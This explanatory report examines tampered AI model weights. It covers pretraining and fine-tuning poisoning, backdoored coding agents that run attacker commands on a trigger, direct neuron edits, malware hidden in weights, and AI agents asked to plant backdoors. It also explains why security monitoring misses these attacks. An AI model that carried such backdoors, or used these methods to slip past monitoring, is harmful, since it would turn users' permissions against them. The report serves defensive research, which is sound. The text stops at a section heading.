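# Tampered AI Model Weights and the Defences That Work at the Level of the Model

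## What model weights are and what security tools watch

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine which output the model gives for an input. A large language model, the kind behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them until the model does well on a very large set of examples.

Tampering with weights means changing them in a way that the model's owner or user did not intend, either by editing the numbers directly or by interfering with the training that produces them. A tampered model can have the same file size as the original, run on the same software and give the same answers to almost every question. Tampering need not involve the malicious programs or suspicious connections that security teams have decades of practice at finding. Researchers and government agencies have therefore proposed defences that work on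 the model: records of where weights came from, inspection of the weights, ways to remove hidden behaviour, and limits on what a model can do, regardless of what it learned in training.

### Weights and the files that hold them

Large language models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units called neurons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of one connection between neurons. A toy neuron with two inputs and two weights is enough to show what a weight does. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, and let the weights be w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.5. The output is

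y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

With both inputs at 1, y = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A program that approves a request whenever y is above zero would approve this one. If only w₂ changes, from −0.5 to −0.9, the same inputs give y = 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the program refuses the request.

The change has no effect when x₂ is 0, because the second weight is then multiplied by 0. A tester who tried only such inputs would see no difference between the two neurons. Neurons in real models usually pass the sum through another function, and a model stacks many layers of them, so tracing the effect of one weight by hand soon becomes impractical.

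A checkpoint is a saved file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights at one point in time. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 16 gigabytes. The checkpoint that an organisation runs is often not the one that the original developer released, since other people make and share altered versions for good reasons:

- A fine-tune is a model that someone has made by training an existing model further on new data, for instance on medical text or on a company's support tickets. Fine-tuning can move every weight.
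- An adapter leaves the original weights in place and adds a small correction to them. In the common LoRA (low-rank adaptation) type, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows deep, the adapter needs only 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4% as many.
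- A quantised copy stores each weight at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the 16-gigabyte file to about 4. The price is rounding: 4 bits can express only 16 different levels, so almost every number shifts a little, and the copy no longer matches the original byte for byte.
- A merge combines the weights of several models into one.

### Why organisations run weights they did not train

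Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, but downloading one can be free. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the US House's select committee on China found that American companies of every size were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems.

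The committees were arguing against this reliance, but the companies themselves supplied the details. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the rental platform Airbnb said that customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one particular model could take six months. Neither company had paid the developers, so spending is a poor measure of how widely such models are used.

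*The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, more than double the combined total of eight other leading open-model builders. Qwen was also the base for 69% of that month's new fine-tunes and adapters, up from 1% in January 2024. A May 2026 survey by SlashData, an analyst firm working with Mozilla, found that 79% of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications used open models, though fewer ran one in production.

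Many organisations therefore depend on a file that strangers made and that other strangers may have altered since, though none of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with Qwen or any other popular model. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Business Standard noted in a 2026 article on open-weight AI that an organisation running weights on its own machines also takes on responsibility for cybersecurity.

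### How an agent turns text into commands

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that its output can run commands, edit files or contact other systems. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of backdoored agents, describes how this works as a loop. The model writes text, and the software around it searches that text for an action in a fixed format. The software carries out the action and adds the result to what the model reads before it writes again.

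Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model writes a short record that names a tool, "run a command", and gives the command that starts the tests. The software runs the command and returns the error message to the model. The model's next record might edit a source file, and the one after that might run the tests again. If the model had mentioned the same command in an ordinary sentence, the software would not have recognised it as an action or run it.

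This loop is why the integrity of weights has become a practical security problem. A tampered chatbot can give a bad answer, which a person may or may not believe, but a tampered agent can act on its own bad output at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent, so often nobody reads the command before it runs. Zeng and colleagues say that whoever controls the weights controls the agent, although, as they also state, the agent's permissions limit the damage. For example, an agent that cannot reach the company's passwords cannot send them to anyone.

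### Theft, tampering and who can do it

*Model Manipulation*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, puts altering, replacing and stealing a model under one heading. Theft is better treated separately because it is a loss of confidentiality. A thief copies the weights, but the owner's model behaves exactly as it did before. Tampering is a loss of integrity, meaning that the model is no longer what its owner takes it to be, and it can happen without any data leaving the owner's systems. Even an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may have, can do harm if a copy has been tampered with.

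Malware stored in a model file is a separate problem. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of model files that carry ordinary malicious code in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance issued jointly with agencies in seven other countries. The code may run when a user loads the file, or an attacker may have hidden it in pieces among the weights. Either way, it has to run as a program on the computer to work. Tampering with a model's behaviour does harm through what the model computes, without adding a program.

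*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" in another sense, mainly to mean people removing the safeguards from their own copy of an open-weight model. Unlike the victim of a backdoor, those people know what they are running.

Five positions give someone the chance to tamper with weights that another person will rely on:

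- A source of training data can influence the weights without ever touching the file, for example by publishing web pages that a developer later collects. CoSAI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, warns that such poisoning need not be sophisticated.
- A fine-tuning contractor returns a checkpoint in which a great many numbers have changed, as the customer asked. The customer has no simple way to tell which changes the job required.
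- An uploader to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish checkpoints, can offer an altered copy of a well-known model. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which leaves more room for a single person to introduce a backdoor.
- An insider with write access can change the weights before deployment. This is the main worry for a developer that keeps its weights private.
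- An intruder in the serving system, the machines that store and run the model, can change or replace the file there. RAND lists stolen credentials, misconfigured systems and weak isolation as ways in.

An attacker who poisons the training data needs the least access but also has the least control, because the developer's training determines how the poisoned examples affect the model. An insider or intruder can set weights to exact values, but only inside one organisation. Someone who uploads a tampered model needs no access to anyone's systems and may reach thousands of users, if they choose that copy.

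### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Most research on tampering concerns backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger is often a phrase in the input. The resulting behaviour or output is called the payload, and for an agent it can be a command. New Zealand's NCSC stresses that the model performs normally the rest of the time. Similarly, the altered toy neuron matched the original whenever x₂ was 0.

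Researchers judge a backdoor's strength mainly by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the payload. If 190 out of 200 such inputs produce the payload, the rate is 95%. The rate does not measure how easily a defender could find the backdoor.

Judging a detector requires both its true-positive rate, the share of tampered models it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it flags by mistake. Zeng and colleagues report that one detector built by an AI agent caught 91.4% of the tampered checkpoints in their test, at a false-positive rate of 9.7%. The study introduced only one kind of tampering, so these figures may not hold for other kinds.

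Although these rates seem good, most of the detector's alarms would be false if tampering were rare. In a collection of 1,000 checkpoints, 10 of them tampered, the detector would flag about 9 of the 10 and about 96 of the 990 clean ones. A reviewer would have to check about 105 checkpoints, of which roughly one in twelve was tampered. If only one checkpoint in the 1,000 were tampered, there would still be nearly 100 false alarms.

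### What network and endpoint tools record

Most large organisations watch for attackers on the network and on individual laptops and servers, which security staff call endpoints. The records from both usually flow into a central platform, called a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which searches them for signs of an attack. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, guidance from a group of national cyber-security agencies, lists the records a SIEM should receive first, so it gives a fair picture of what defenders can see.

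Network tools mostly record connections. Firewalls log the traffic they block and the outbound traffic they allow. Routers produce NetFlow records, which show which addresses exchanged data and how much, but not the contents. Web proxies log the addresses that users and programs request, and intrusion-detection systems raise an alert when traffic matches a pattern their makers associate with attacks. Some gateways and proxies also inspect the content of the traffic they handle.

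Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software does the equivalent job on each machine. It logs program starts, file downloads, recent commands, and the addresses and ports the machine has used. It also records new scheduled tasks, changes to system settings and failed attempts to open protected files. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes this collection as continuous, with automated analysis for threats as the data comes in.

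Traditional antivirus software compares each file with a database of known malicious patterns and hashes, as CyberDefenders' *Endpoint Detection and Response (EDR)* explains. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. The software can match a malicious file only if someone has already come across that file or something like it.

When an employee downloads a 16-gigabyte checkpoint and starts to use it, these tools can record a connection to a model hub, a large file and a new process that runs the model. If the model is part of an agent, the EDR software can also log each command the agent runs, and the network tools can log any connection that follows. None of these entries describes the numbers in the checkpoint file.

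## Why network and endpoint monitoring can miss tampered weights

The argument that ordinary security monitoring can miss tampered weights has four premises:

1. Network and endpoint tools judge files, processes and connections.
2. A tampered checkpoint in a data-only format, which holds numbers and no code, differs from a clean one only in its numbers.
3. The hidden behaviour stays absent until its trigger appears.
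4. When the behaviour appears, it acts through permissions that the agent already has.

If all four premises hold, the tools record nothing unusual before the trigger arrives, and what they record afterwards looks like the agent's normal work. Monitoring can therefore miss tampering, but it may not always do so, because each premise has exceptions, some of them useful to defenders.

### Model files that can run code

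Some checkpoint formats can contain code as well as numbers. For years, people usually saved models with pickle, Python's built-in method of writing objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the model, and some of these instructions call Python functions. In a normal file, these calls set up the model's parts, but in a malicious file they can run almost any command on the user's computer while the file is loading.

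*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. The code in these models collects details of the system, steals credentials or gives an attacker remote control. Endpoint and network tools are designed to catch this activity, so a malicious pickle file is a poor example of an attack they cannot detect.

Scanners can also find the code before anyone loads the file, but general antivirus software is not enough. Hugging Face runs every uploaded file through an open-source antivirus program, but its guide *Pickle Scanning* says the program does not cover pickle exploits. The site therefore runs a second scan that lists the functions each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones.

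False alarms are common because harmless files import some of the same functions as malicious ones. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. Their own scanner also examines how a file would use each function. On a test set they built, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The paper also found that existing scanners can miss malicious code when they read a file differently from the software that loads it.

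Another defence is to restrict what a pickle file may do. Since January 2025 PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, has by default allowed only a short list of functions during loading. The restriction also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models keep working.

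Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the instructions. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a file consists of a short header that describes the arrays of weights, followed by the raw numbers. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, but 9.3% of the 10,023 popular repositories that Qin and colleagues examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026, still contained pickle files.

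A model file can contain more than data even if it doesn't use pickle. Some other formats describe a whole model, including its structure and any custom parts, and the loading software has to turn that description back into a working program. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, each of which let a crafted file run code. Safetensors stores only weights, so the loading software has much less to do. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited Safetensors and reported one code-execution flaw, which was in a utility for converting PyTorch files.

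The second premise therefore holds for a weights-only file. If the toy neuron's two weights were in a safetensors file, changing −0.5 to −0.9 would leave the header unchanged. A scanner would find a well-formed file with no code in it both before and after the change. The file's hash would change, but that helps only a user who knows the correct hash.

The download may look normal too. Many companies keep ready-to-run software, including models, in stores called container registries. *Silent Sabotage*, a study by Oliveira and Fiser at the security company Trend Micro, found 8,817 supposedly private registries that anyone on the internet could open. The servers' responses suggested that 6,259 of these would also accept uploads, though the study did not test this. If an intruder replaced a model in such a registry, the owner's network log would show the usual machine fetching the usual package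 from the usual address.

### Malware stored in the numbers

Weights can also conceal an ordinary malicious program. A large model has so many weights that small changes to each barely affect its answers, which leaves room to store other data. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Trust Your Model?*, tested this with the MaleficNet 2.0 technique and 12 known pieces of malware, the largest just under two megabytes. In models with enough room, image-recognition accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points.

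They then submitted files to a service that runs 32 anti-malware engines. Between 62% and 92% of the engines flagged each of six programs in its original form, but none flagged the same programs inside the weights. The technique had spread each piece of the malware across many weights, which destroyed the patterns that such engines match.

The result is serious for file scanning, but other code still has to extract the malware and start it. Hitaj and colleagues put that code in the pickle part of the model file and suggested that a separate application could do this instead. PyTorch's restricted loader now blocks such code in the pickle by default, and a safetensors file has no place for it. So an attacker would need to get a second program onto the machine, where endpoint tools can record it.

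Antivirus software might overlook the program that extracts malware from the weights, since it can consist of little more than arithmetic. The extracted malware, however, has to run like any other malware, and Hitaj and colleagues did not study how to hide it at that stage. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) reports that real attacks with compromised models have so far usually kept the malicious code outside the weights.

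Wood and Stringer also tested a way to destroy stored malware without finding it first. The toy neuron adds w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and the sum is the same in either order. Similarly, a defender can shuffle the order of neurons throughout a large model, along with the weights that connect them, and get the same outputs apart from small rounding errors. The shuffle scrambles any program stored in the original order. Earlier versions of this defence moved fewer than two thirds of a language model's weights, but Wood and Stringer's moved all of them in standard designs, and every extraction they tried afterwards failed.

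Shuffling would not stop a backdoor, because the shuffled model gives the same output for every input, including inputs that contain the trigger. A backdoor also doesn't need an extracting program that endpoint tools could record.

### Weights changed after loading

A running model uses a copy of its weights in memory, usually on a GPU, the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic. Changing this copy doesn't alter the file on disk, so checking the file won't reveal the tampering.

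*BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes a program that checks a checkpoint against a signed list of hashes before loading it. The program rejected the altered version but, according to the study, cannot detect changes made after the check. Even if the check runs immediately before loading, an attacker may be able to change the weights after they are hashed and before they reach the GPU. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a computer's main processor can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025).

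Software that runs alongside a model can alter its weights in memory. *Hands Off* (2026), by Stojaczyk and Tinoco of the security company Stealthium, describes a laboratory demonstration with a small model. A malicious software library changed some weights in GPU memory, and the model then gave a very different answer to the same question. The model's file on disk did not change, and the edit itself opened no files and started no new process.

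Stealthium sells a sensor that links work on the GPU to the code that requested it, and the company reports that the sensor revealed the edit. If so, the first premise describes the tools most organisations have today, and other tools could record more. But the company's claim that there was "nothing to scan" is too strong. The malicious library had to reach the machine, and a file scan or an inventory of installed software might have found it.

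Attackers can also exploit the memory hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs with a common type of graphics memory. The attack reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%. A later attack, GPUBreach, cut accuracy from 80% to zero in some demonstrations, according to ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026).

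Damage on this scale does not fit the third premise, because the model fails all the time, not just when a trigger appears, and anyone who retests its accuracy will notice. Planting a backdoor requires far more precise changes. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of how to plant one, cites a finding that only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable, and the vulnerable cells differ from one device to the next. Unintended flips can also overwhelm the backdoor. But this obstacle may not last. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes an attack called GeForge that uses bit-flips to gain read and write access to GPU memory. An attacker with that access would no longer depend on where the vulnerable cells are.

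A check at loading time cannot catch changes made to the weights afterwards, so some researchers want checks to continue while the model runs. *SILK* (2026) proposes an AI chip design that verifies weights and other data as they move through memory.

### What the logs show when an agent misbehaves

Suppose a company uses an agent to repair its servers. The agent is allowed to run commands and install software from a public package site. A web service stops because a software library is missing, so the agent downloads and installs the library, then restarts the service.

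The agent's model has a backdoor. A week later the agent is working on another fault, and an error message it reads contains the trigger. It downloads a second package from the same site. The repair does not require this package, which contains a malicious program. The company's records would look like this:

| Record | Legitimate download | Illegitimate download |
|---|---|---|
| File scan of the checkpoint | Well-formed weights, no code | The same, because the file has not changed |
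| File scan of the package | No match with known malware | A match only if the scanner's database covers this program |
| Process log | The agent's software starts the download tool under its usual account | The same, with a different package name |
| Network log | An allowed connection to the package site | The same site, at a different time and with a different amount of data |

The hidden behaviour did not occur during the week between the two downloads, so no tool could have recorded it. A trial period before the agent went into service would also have missed it, unless the trigger happened to come up. When the agent did misbehave, it used the account, download tool and connection that the company had given it for repairs.

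The fourth premise is weaker when the payload makes the agent do something it does not normally do. If the agent tried to open a protected password file, the endpoint software could log the failed attempt. If it contacted an unfamiliar address, the web proxy would record that address and another tool might raise an alert. An attacker who uploads a tampered model for strangers to download cannot know what each company allows, so some payloads will attempt actions that a company does not allow.

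Even in the example, the process log contains the name of the package from the second download, and a reviewer who compared the log with the repair request could ask why the agent downloaded it. Endpoint software also records any new processes, connections and scheduled tasks that the malicious program creates once it starts. If someone identifies the package as malicious a month later, the company can use the stored logs to find which machines downloaded it and when. It can then isolate those machines and stop the agent, even if nobody yet understands why the agent acted as it did.

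The logs would not show that the weights were the cause. A clean model might have chosen the wrong package by mistake or followed instructions planted in the error message, or an intruder might have been using the agent's account. If the company wrongly blames the error message, and only deletes it and cleans the server, it will leave the tampered model in use.

Some payloads would not stand out even in complete logs. An agent might weaken a security setting in a file that it had permission to edit and that its job required it to change. The endpoint software would record the edit, but someone would have to read and understand the new setting to see the harm.

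## How model weights come to be corrupted

Attackers can corrupt weights at several stages. They can plant text that a developer will collect for training, slip bad examples into fine-tuning data, publish their own fine-tune or adapter, or edit a finished checkpoint. Attackers generally have less control when they use methods that require less access.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks at all of these stages, but they used different payloads and measured success differently, so success rates are rarely comparable between studies.

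### Poisoned pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection, much of it from the public web. An attacker at this stage needs only to get documents into the collection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training collection.

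Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share soon becomes impractical to supply. The largest models in the study by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At 0.1%, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used.

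The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that far fewer documents were enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

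The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple payload, gibberish, which Souly and colleagues chose partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They left open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

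Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder and more dangerous case. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a command line. The payload was a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. One type of trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of test prompts on which an agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries:

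| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text in the user's request | Rare string planted by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 tries works is reasonable when the attacker gets many chances, but it makes the rates look high. An average success rate of about 8% per try could produce the 92.7% figure.

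The attack also became much weaker with less poison. In a single training run, the researchers cut the poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 2,500, and the largest agent then produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts containing the planted string, again within 32 tries. Those 2,500 short documents held slightly more text than the 250 longer ones that reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study. A small amount of poison may therefore be enough to disrupt a model but not to take control of an agent.

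Hu and colleagues expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attacks were more successful on larger models. But all three of their models were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. It is unknown whether the trend would continue far beyond 4 billion weights.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed these backdoors. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Filtering the training text would also be difficult, because the more effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing.

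### Poisoned fine-tuning data and agent records

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, and developers usually choose them with more care. To tamper with them, an attacker has to become a supplier of examples or interfere with one, for example by infiltrating a contractor that writes them. Souly and colleagues point out that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to alter web pages.

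The researchers did test what would happen if such an attacker succeeded. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's public service. The backdoor made the models comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. With Llama, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the GPT-3.5 experiments showed the same pattern. A developer therefore cannot count on a large clean dataset to offset a few poisoned examples.

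Agents give attackers another way in. To train a cheap agent, a developer may have a more capable one carry out tasks, record what it saw and did at each step, and use the records, called traces, as training examples. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, compared three attacks on this process, each with different access:

- A data supplier provides traces that already contain the malicious action.
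- A model supplier publishes a base model with a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean traces.
- An outsider changes a web page or the output of a tool that the more capable agent will use. The page misleads the agent into a malicious action, and the developer's own software records that action as an example to learn from.

An instruction that an outsider hides in a web page would normally affect only the agent that reads it. If the developer trains later agents on that agent's traces, the instruction can alter all of them, even though the outsider never touches the training data or the weights.

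The researchers tested models with 3 to 8 billion weights on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and on web-browsing tasks. All three attacks worked. A small number of poisoned traces made an agent leak confidential user information with over 80% success, while the agent still did its normal tasks well. Four guardrail models, which screen what another model reads or writes, failed to stop the leaks, as did one defence that examines weights.

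In the outsider's case, 200 of the 4,000 traces for the shop tasks (5%) and 1,242 of the 54,000 for web browsing (2.3%) were poisoned. An attacker might well reach 5% if a developer collects traces from a handful of sites, but reaching even 2.3% of a collection drawn from the whole web would be much harder. The attacker must also know which actions the agent's software accepts, although developers often publish this.

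### Malicious fine-tunes and adapters

An attacker who does the fine-tuning can train a backdoor into an open-weight model and publish the result as an improved version, without having to slip examples into someone else's training data. Microsoft's security researchers see this as a particular threat to programmers. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

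*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how much poisoned data such an attack takes. The team, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, fine-tuned two recent open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, on about 2,400 clean coding sessions and a varying number of poisoned ones. They then tested the models on software projects that were not used in training.

With up to 240 poisoned sessions, a tenth of the number of clean ones, the attack never succeeded on these unfamiliar projects. With 600 sessions it succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and payload, and with 1,200 in 84% to 95%. An outside supplier would struggle to get that much poison into someone else's dataset, but a person who controls the whole training run can use as much as they like.

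The fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which could expose the attack. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to repair, the smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Further training on ordinary coding tasks raised it to 40.9% without weakening the backdoor. The larger model's score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and stayed there, although most of the remaining gap came from tasks on which it ran out of time. Syros and colleagues describe the lost performance as mostly or wholly recovered, which fits the smaller model better than the larger one. A user who reran the benchmark on the larger model might notice the difference.

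The payload also has to suit the software around the model. Two backdoored models succeeded in 97% and 91% of trials with Claude Code, the coding agent whose format the poisoned sessions had used, but in only 37% and 63% with Codex, another coding agent. An attacker can exploit this dependence. The researchers built a backdoor that worked only in a chosen agent program, so a company that tested the model in a different program would have seen nothing wrong. However, the trigger appeared in these models' written reasoning before they acted, and an alert reader could have caught it there.

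The researchers first planted the backdoor with LoRA, a method that produces small adapters. The backdoor already worked at that stage, so a change small enough to fit in an adapter could hold it. In their scenario the attacker publishes a complete checkpoint, and they did not test an adapter distributed on its own. In that case, the victim would keep a genuine base model and download only a small addition to it. Checking the base model's hash would not detect the backdoor, because the harmful weights would be in the adapter file.

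### Direct edits to a finished checkpoint

An insider, intruder or uploader who can change a checkpoint directly does not need to influence its training at all.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security brought this possibility to public attention with a demonstration called PoisonGPT. As Zeng and colleagues recount, Mithril's researchers edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 6 billion weights, to state one chosen falsehood. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The falsehood appeared in a chatbot's answer, which a reader could have checked.

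Zeng and colleagues did something similar to models that run agents. Large models contain many neurons that hardly affect their answers to normal inputs. They found that changing fewer than ten of these neurons could make a model produce a short command when the trigger appeared. The edit requires far less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. Even a short command can do great damage if it fetches a longer program from elsewhere.

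The attack's success rate varied widely between models. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-weight model for command-line work, the researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer, using only 23 example sessions to guide the edit. The attack succeeded in at least 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it succeeded in 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The payload did not appear in any test session without the trigger.

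This attack also worked unreliably across different agent programs. The researchers made one edit to the Qwen model that had to work with several programs, each with its own command format. The edit succeeded in 75% and 26% of sessions with two programs whose formats they had used to prepare it, and in 40% with a program whose format they had not used.

Ordinary benchmark scores changed little. The unedited Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. The researchers gave each model only one attempt at each task, so chance could account for that gap. Someone who tested an edited version without knowing the original's scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

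The high success rates come mostly from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the edited model the text of a session up to the trigger and checked whether its predictions contained the whole payload, which in the main tests was a harmless command. In a real attack, the agent would have to reach the trigger during its own work and then write the payload in a form that the surrounding software accepted and had permission to carry out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tests in which the models act freely are still needed. They also found that the edits leave traces in the weights that inspection can often find.

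### Edits made by AI agents

Working out which of a model's billions of weights to change used to require considerable expertise, but the amount needed is falling. The central idea behind the edit by Zeng and colleagues came from Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. The researchers then spent months developing and testing it.

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) went further and had AI agents edit the weights. Other researchers had already shown that a leading language model can improve a small model's mathematics by inspecting and changing its weights directly, without training it. Dabholkar and colleagues, from Purdue and Stony Brook universities, used this approach to put backdoors in five small models that process images and text. Three of the models decide whether an image is safe to publish, and two read text in images such as scanned documents.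 The trigger was a change to the image too faint for people to see.

The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had no internet access and could not look up published attacks. Their backdoors made the moderation models accept 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged as unsafe. The two text-reading models gave the attacker's answer for 78% to 100% of the altered images, depending on the model and the test set. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Each successful run cost less than $30 and altered less than 0.03% of the model's weights. The successful runs on the moderation models took one to two and a half hours.

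Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one run, an attempt by the Mythos agent on the smallest moderation model. So an attacker using a commercial AI service may face some resistance, but that resistance was unreliable in this study.

Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that someone can plant a backdoor simply by asking an agent to do it, but they also gave their agents editing tools, sample images, a general method to follow and a private server that scored each attempt. Building this set-up takes some knowledge of machine learning, though much less than devising the edits by hand, and other people can then reuse it. The targets were also easier than a coding agent, because a moderation model needs to give only one wrong verdict and the text-reading models had to produce only a single short answer. The study does not show that an agent could plant an equally reliable backdoor in a large model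 that has to carry out a task over many steps. Agents may also help defenders, since one that inspected the weights flagged all the edited models in the study.

### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

All the success rates above come from experiments in which researchers attacked models they had trained or altered themselves. None of these studies documents a criminal or a government using a behavioural backdoor against real victims. PoisonGPT came closest to a real incident, because the altered model was on a public hub, but its makers put it there to demonstrate the risk.

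In the week Microsoft publicised the technique of Zeng and colleagues, the company had not seen attackers use it, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. One company's observation is little evidence of whether attackers use other kinds of backdoor, or of what they have done since.

The malicious model files found on Hugging Face mostly carry ordinary code, not hidden behaviour. Attackers have good reason to prefer code while it still works, because it can run as soon as someone loads the file. A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if the victim chooses the tampered model, connects it to useful tools and later gives it an input that contains the trigger.

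The lack of confirmed cases is still weak evidence that nobody has tried. Most of the backdoored models in these studies passed ordinary tests, and investigators could not tell from an agent's logs that its weights had caused the behaviour. To confirm a case, they would need a saved copy of the checkpoint and would have to reproduce the behaviour with it. They would also need evidence that someone had planted the behaviour, because models can learn harmful behaviour from badly chosen training data without any attacker.

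## What signatures and provenance records can prove

To confirm that someone tampered with a model, investigators need to know which file was running and who made it. A company choosing a model needs the same information before using it. Signatures and provenance records can supply this information, but a corrupted model can still have a valid signature.

### From a hash to a signed manifest

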